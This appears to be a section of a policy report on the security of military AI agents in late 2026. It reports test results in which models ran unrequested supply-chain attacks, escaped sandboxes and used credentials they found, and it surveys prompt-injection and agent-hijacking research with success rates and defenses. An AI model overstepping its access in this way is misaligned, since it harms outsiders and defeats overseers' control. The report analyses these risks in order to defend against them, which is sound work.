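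In September the institute reported on a simulation, involving no real systems, in which models attacked targets outside their assignment by tampering with software that other people would install. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported the figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked either model to carry out the attack, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again off.

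The newer model overstepped more than four times as often. This is evidence against Hegseth's assumption in January that models grow "more robust every day," and against treating a new version as a routine update. But the figures count only completed attacks, and Astra is also the more capable attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol may have made attempts that failed, so the difference may partly reflect skill. Completed attacks still matter more than attempts to a network's defenders, whatever explains the difference.

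### Experiments with permissions and hidden instructions

A greater danger for most agents in government offices is that someone else takes control of their access, since they will not be told to attack anything. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites where its user has logged in. The team found two security flaws and at first thought OpenAI's protections made them useless to an attacker. When the team combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. Separate reviews of the software and the model's behavior could easily have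 missed this attack.

Larger experiments use simulated workplaces. *AgentDojo* (2024), by Edoardo Debenedetti, Jie Zhang, Mislav Balunović and colleagues, has 97 tasks, such as handling email or making payments, and 629 cases in which the data contain hostile instructions. One defense, which is close to least privilege, made the agent choose the tools it needed before it read any data, then removed the rest. With this defense, the hostile instructions succeeded in only 7.5% of cases. The defense is limited because in 17% of cases the tools required for the task were also enough to carry out the attack.

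Low rates on such tests can also be misleading. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), NIST staff described testing an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The strongest known attack worked 11% of the time, but after specialists wrote new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Agent Network's agents are meant to scan incoming reports all day, which would give an attacker many more than 25 attempts.

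*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan et al., 2025) measures how a stricter design affects an agent's usefulness. One model plans the work from the user's request and never sees the contents of untrusted documents. A second model reads the documents but cannot use any tools. The software labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before the agent acts. The agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these protections and 84% without them, a relative loss of about 8%. That is a fairly small loss for a system that handles war plans, and slightly below the 10% at which access limits stopped being worthwhile in the earlier fictional example, though office tasks in a simulation are only a rough guide to military value.

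Relying on the agent's own discretion works much less well. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues at Salesforce gave agents a simulated business database and 19 kinds of task. They also tested whether the agents would withhold private customer information and internal company data from people who should not have it. By default, the agents almost never did. Instructions to protect sensitive information helped, but often made the agents worse at their tasks. When an agent has wide access to a network and decides who may receive its answers, security depends on its ability to withhold information.

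### What carries over to defense networks

Isolation would have prevented much of the harm to outsiders. An agent on a classified network without an internet connection cannot search for exposed logins online or break into a company like Hugging Face. But OpenAI also believed its sandboxes were isolated. Classified networks need software updates and exchange data with other networks, and each of those connections could give an agent a way out, as OpenAI's package server did. The military guards such connections far more carefully than OpenAI did, so an escape is less likely, but the exchanges Trump ordered in June would create more of them.

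Isolation doesn't stop an agent from reading too much inside the network. An agent with inherited permissions can read the 39,800 documents unrelated to the port without breaking in anywhere. In the summer's incidents at Hugging Face and in Victoria, agents also used credentials that they came across. People leave passwords and access keys in shared folders on many office networks. An agent that reads every folder will probably find some of them, and it could then open systems that its user was never allowed to enter.

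An agent that exceeds its authorized access might also take longer to discover inside a defense network. Hugging Face noticed intruders in its systems within days, but an agent working under a colonel's login already has access, and its searches look like hers in the logs.

The best reason to discount these incidents is that the Department mostly buys finished products, which come with more protections than OpenAI's test models had. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It ran these experiments itself, on a test it designed after the incident, and calls some of them preliminary, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that an ordinary office assistant on GenAI.mil would rarely behave like the agents in ExploitGym. However, a military customer that wants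 a model for cyber operations may need some of the same protections removed, which would make that agent more like the ones OpenAI tested.

The Department also depends on suppliers to report what they find. ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil on August 31, 20 days after OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach and 10 days before it told Australia. The Hugging Face attack was public by then, so defense officials knew of the general danger. But unless OpenAI told them about the Medicare breach before it told Australia, they opened the product to millions of staff without knowing that another of the company's models had broken into a government system.

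## September to December 2026: controls kept, added and loosened

In the last four months of 2026, the Department added new checks on AI-generated software to its policy. It also began giving AI systems more of the work that people had done, such as classifying information and defending networks. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, but officials did not publicly cite that summer's incidents as a reason for tightening or loosening controls.

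| Change | Effect on safeguards | Stated aim | Did officials cite the summer's incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software instruction, September 8 | Adds review of AI-written code and testing before deployment; cuts repeat assessments | Faster delivery and more reuse of software | No |
| Classification pilot, October 5 | Moves part of a human judgment to AI | Fewer errors and less data trapped in separate systems | Not in the published parts of the memo |
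| Army Cyber Command's agents, October 12 | Relaxes human checks one task at a time | Staying ahead of attackers | Not as a reason, though the commander said his own agents had not strayed |
| Identity prototype, November 6 | Could tighten access limits | Replacing slow, fragmented login systems | Not in the published parts of the notice |
| Fiscal 2027 defense bill, unfinished on December 1 | Would require incident reports and also speed up deployment | Tracking AI failures and fielding models quickly | No; the House provisions date from May, before the incidents became public |
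| Drone command memo, November 30 | No known effect on agents' data access | Uniting the military's drone programs | Not in the published parts of the memo |

### AI-written code

Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, signed DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) on August 31, and it took effect on September 8. The instruction applies to nearly all of the Department's software, classified or not and at any price. It exempts software funded from research and prototype budgets until it moves into "acquisition or operational use." Many agents begin as prototypes, and a prototype of the Army's command system quickly reached soldiers in a live exercise. Whether the instruction covers such software can depend on when operational use is considered to begin.

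Davies classes AI-generated code as "unverified input," so developers cannot assume it is sound just because a capable model wrote it. Before adding it to a product, they must check it for security holes, logical errors, safety problems and license violations. They must also test it about as rigorously as human-written code. A person must review and approve any change AI makes to a function critical to security or safety. For other changes, each service or agency decides how much review the risk requires.

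The approval rule matters for AI agents because the code that limits their access is critical to security. If a coding agent rewrote the code that decides which folders the port planner's agent can open, a person would have to approve the change. But the approval rule covers only changes to software, so the planner's agent could read all 40,000 of her documents without anyone having to approve it.

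Development teams remain "fully accountable" for the code their AI tools produce. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong. That possibility gives programmers a personal reason to be careful.

Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and keep that record with the product's other security evidence. If a model is later found to be flawed or tampered with, the Department can find the software that teams wrote with it. An earlier draft of the instruction called this record an "AI Bill of Materials," according to code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a Department guide for software teams. The final instruction keeps the requirement but doesn't use that name. The record covers how developers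 made a program, so it doesn't replace a log of what an agent read on a given day.

One requirement seems to reach beyond coding. For each "AI-enabled capability," the service or agency must assess the risks of its specific use, set measurable performance benchmarks, confirm before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep measuring afterwards. This restores some of the testing duty that Trump dropped from presidential policy in June. It is weaker than Biden's version, which called for an outside evaluator where practicable, because the organization fielding the system also chooses the benchmarks and decides what counts as satisfactory. But the requirement appears under the heading "AI in Software Development," so a program manager could argue that it applies only to coding tools.

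The minimum security requirements for all covered software include least privilege, authentication and "injection prevention." Because an agent is software, this is a firmer basis for narrow access than anything in the January strategy. But engineers have long used "injection" for hostile commands typed into a web form, and Davies does not specify whether she also means prompt injection. She also does not explain whether an agent with exactly as much access as its user satisfies least privilege, which is the most important question about inherited permissions.

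Elsewhere DoW favors speed. It tells teams to treat testing and security scans as "continuous activities, not final gates." Authorizing officials "will accept" standard evidence from approved software platforms and grant reciprocity without repeating the assessment. Hicks's 2024 memorandum made an exception where the risk was too great, but Davies does not repeat it here. The evidence must list remaining weaknesses, so a second official will see them, but it covers the software and not the data an agent could reach at the new site.

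Davies still requires periodic independent government tests of cybersecurity, even where automated checks run continuously. She also requires suppliers to report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities by a deadline her office sets, which makes the Department somewhat less dependent on their goodwill. However, a supplier could plausibly not report that its model misused a stolen login in the supplier's own laboratory, because the incident would not necessarily expose a vulnerability in the product the Department bought.

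Any service or agency can request an exception through an online portal, and the instruction sets no standard for granting one. Since the instruction is Department policy, the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of it too.

### An AI system for classifying information

Classification starts with one of several hundred officials who have the authority to classify information for the first time. The official might decide, for example, that the range at which a new sonar detects mines is secret. That decision goes into a guide, which everyone who later writes about the sonar is supposed to follow when marking documents.

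On October 5, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for managing sensitive information. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that Feinberg wants a small first deployment within six months. The Air Force's top civilian will run the pilot, which will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Department's original classification decisions.

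As a "reference", ACME could be a searchable record of decisions that officials have made, or it could make the decisions itself. A searchable record would be far more useful than hundreds of outdated guides and would leave the judgment to officials. Feinberg's phrase "automated security classification capability" suggests that ACME would make at least some of the decisions. But Executive Order 13526 reserves original classification for the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority, and Feinberg cannot change a president's order. Most likely, ACME will propose a classification and an official will sign it. The protection would then depend on whether the official has time to disagree, as it does with AI-drafted accreditation files.

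Feinberg argues that the present system produces wrong classifications and "slows innovation by trapping vital data in stovepipes," meaning systems that don't share with one another. Hegseth made much the same complaint about data hoarding in January, but he responded by making it harder for an office to refuse a request. Feinberg wants to correct the labels that justify many refusals. Where a label is wrong, correcting it is the better approach because it settles the matter for every later request.

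Lawrence describes an August notice to industry that listed problems with the existing process, including outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification, and put the backlog of paper records at roughly 140 million pages. If a person needed two minutes to review a page, clearing that backlog would take about 2,300 people a full year. The Department will not find that many people, so without automation most of the pages will go unread.

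Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, sees merit in the plan. Automation could catch information that people have protected too much, too little or under the wrong label. Over-classified material may not reach units or allies that need it, or may reach them too late. He also thinks most of the information isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter much.

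Wallin worries about the rest because an AI system can repeat a mistake faster than people can, and the information may go out before anyone notices. Allies might receive more of it, and an adversary who cannot break into American systems might break into theirs. Releases that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined. If ACME mislabeled 1% of the backlog, it would get 1.4 million pages wrong. People might do worse, so a fair trial has to measure ACME's and people's error rates on the same documents, and count errors that expose information separately from those that withhold it. Wallin also questioned how short the pilot seemed.

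The pilot matters for agents because labels are one of the few things that access software can check automatically. The port planner can open a badly marked report and recognize from its contents that it belongs somewhere else, but a document store uses mainly the label and permissions to determine what her agent gets. Accurate labels would therefore make tight limits on agents more practical. But a label that is too low makes a file available to every agent on that network, and an agent searching all day is much more likely than a person to find it. If ACME wrongly marks a file unclassified, the executive order's need-to-know condition also stops applying in practice, because people handle the file as though it had never been secret.

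The Department did not immediately answer questions about which AI models the pilot would use.

### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command is relaxing human checks more cautiously. In April it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of nearly a dozen people under a colonel, to build agents for a handful of jobs such as data engineering. By October the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's leader, described the method at an Army conference on October 12, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The task force trains the agents and has them practice in a sandbox. People check the agents' work, retrain them, and over time let them operate on the Army's part of the Department's network.

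"As they get trained and learn, we open the framework up," Eubank said. MeriTalk (2026) reports that for each task, the team asks whether the agent can do it alone or a person should still check it. Eubank said that all the work has a human in the loop for now, but he also described the agents checking in with a human team every day. A daily review can catch an agent that drifts over a week, but unlike approval before an action, it can't stop an agent from deleting a server. Eubank did not explain which kind of check applies to which task.

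This change deliberately loosens human approval, and it has a better basis than most of the year's other changes because the agents have to perform well first. Eubank also said the command treats each agent like a human operator who is "only allowed to do so much." That sounds close to least privilege, though he did not say whether each agent has its own account.

He said none of the agents "have strayed to this point." That is encouraging but hard to weigh without knowing how many tasks they have done. If 100 similar tasks produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit would be about 0.3%. The record also applies only to the model that produced it, so if the command replaces that model, it should tighten the checks again until the new one has its own record. That would fit awkwardly with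 Hegseth's wish for the latest models within 30 days.

Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said on the same panel, "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears." He argued that attackers will use AI whatever rules the government adopts, so defenders need it too. He referred to "bad actors" and did not name China in the published remarks. Pugh is right that refusing to use agents would leave defenders slower than automated attackers. That is a reason to use agents, but it doesn't show which checks the Army should drop. Eubank's task-by-task method already lets the Army adopt agents while keeping the checks it still needs.

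Human approval changes more in Project Griffin, the Army's program for agents that detect and respond to intruders. Pugh said the first awards would pay for agents that act on their own "within prescribed parameters of a human operator, or even in conjunction with that." A person would approve the limits beforehand instead of each response, which may be unavoidable when an attack lasts minutes. The limits then have to account for the agent's mistakes as well as the attacker's actions, because an intruder who learns what triggers a response could trick the agent into cutting off healthy machines.

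### Whose permissions an agent gets

Officials at civilian agencies discussed inherited permissions more directly. At a conference in Washington on October 21, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, said, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles." He thinks today's models are not mature enough unless an agency has a strong risk framework, has analyzed its networks and keeps a well-protected buffer zone between them and the outside. His starting point is to give each agent the minimum access, MeriTalk (2026) reports.

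Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, because they have lost staff and contract support. He would let AI agents work and report back, with narrow privileges and constant monitoring to contain their mistakes. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and said a human must always be in the loop. Phogat's approach is safer if an agency has enough people. Rojas's is more realistic for an understaffed agency, but it makes access limits more important because no person will be checking each step.

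Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal wanted the controls placed outside the agent. A gateway would inspect what goes in and out and could cut off access, each agent would get only the privileges needed for its part of a job, and the employee responsible would have a kill switch. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," he said. Fortinet sells security products, but his advice matches the experiments in which models told to protect data still gave it away.

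The Pentagon's own identity system could make such limits possible. On November 6, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Department's shared networks, invited companies to propose a prototype for managing identities, credentials and access at Impact Levels 5 and 6, which hold sensitive unclassified and secret information. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, lists the faults DISA wants to fix: fragmented directories, very slow access across the services, some workflows that break financial rules on separating staff roles, and old software that cannot reassess a user's circumstances at each request.

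That last fault matters most for agents. A system that evaluates each request could distinguish the port planner's agent from the planner herself and let the agent access only the port plan. The Department calls this approach zero trust because being inside the network doesn't give anyone automatic access.

The published description does not mention AI agents. It refers to "DoW users" and to knowing "who is on the network." The detailed requirements are not public. They could cover agents, since identity systems often issue credentials to devices and programs as well as people, but there is no public evidence that they do. Timing is also a problem, because DISA has until September 2027 to provide an identity system for the whole Department, while GenAI.mil and Agent Network are already under way.

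The clearest federal proposal on agents' access, the AI INSIGHT Act, is for civilian agencies. The bill, introduced by Representative Matt Van Epps, would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency help those agencies track the agents they run, hold each one to least privilege, monitor its activity and switch it off when needed. Van Epps called every agent "a new potential target for adversaries," according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The bill is not law, and it would not cover the Department's networks. The more limited safeguard in the Department's software guide is to keep AI-generated outputs away from classified and other sensitive data until the team has validated guardrails for that kind of data.

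### Congress and the last directive of the year

The defense bill for fiscal 2027 also pointed both ways. Three sections in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, published in subcommittee form in May, would affect military AI most directly:

- The Department would have to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through to use.
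- Its AI office would create a framework for bringing models onto Department platforms rapidly, including their security and authorization.
- The Department would update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that recommends or influences decisions about using force.

The first would add a safeguard that the Department had no legal duty to provide. It covers only AI systems "within the Department," so an incident like the Medicare breach in OpenAI's own training might still go unreported. The second would write the January strategy's speed into law but combine it with security and governance. The third would be the most relevant to Agent Network because it covers software that prepares options for a commander as well as weapons that fire by themselves. The policy would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement and auditability. The committee's summaries do not mention how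 much data an agent may read.

Basumallik and colleagues compared the House and Senate bills in July. The House bill would give the Department a year to update the weapons policy, far longer than the 90 days in Trump's June memorandum, and would require procedures to identify the commanders who authorize, supervise and end a use of force. The Senate bill prescribed much more but did not directly address the existing power to waive the policy. Both bills also included provisions on using AI agents "at scale and speed," so Congress was promoting agents while it considered how to supervise them.

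The House committee approved its bill 44 to 12 on June 4, MeriTalk reported, and the Senate Armed Services Committee sent its bill, *S. 4784* (2026), to the full chamber on June 15. The House narrowly passed its version in July. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version that month in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* shows. The text was still not final on December 1, and House leaders of both parties wanted to add limits on AI chip exports to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Rivalry with China was a reason for more restrictions here, but they would apply to chip sales, not to the Department's agents.

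The closest thing to a response to AI failures came from outside the bill, when more than two dozen House members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus that would assess incidents in which systems malfunction or attackers compromise them. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, signaled that they would look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Even if Congress passes a law, the administration may not follow it. War on the Rocks reports that, in response to some provisions of the previous year's defense act, the administration has denied that Congress can limit its power, and that it has refused outright to follow others.

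The latest Department directive to become public by early December dealt with drones. On November 30, the leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, gave themselves until December 4 to send the services guidance and until December 31 to consult Congress on the powers the command needs. The command should be partly operational by October 1, 2027. The leaders wrote in a memo that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The published parts of the memo set no rules for what an AI agent may read or how the Department should log its activity.
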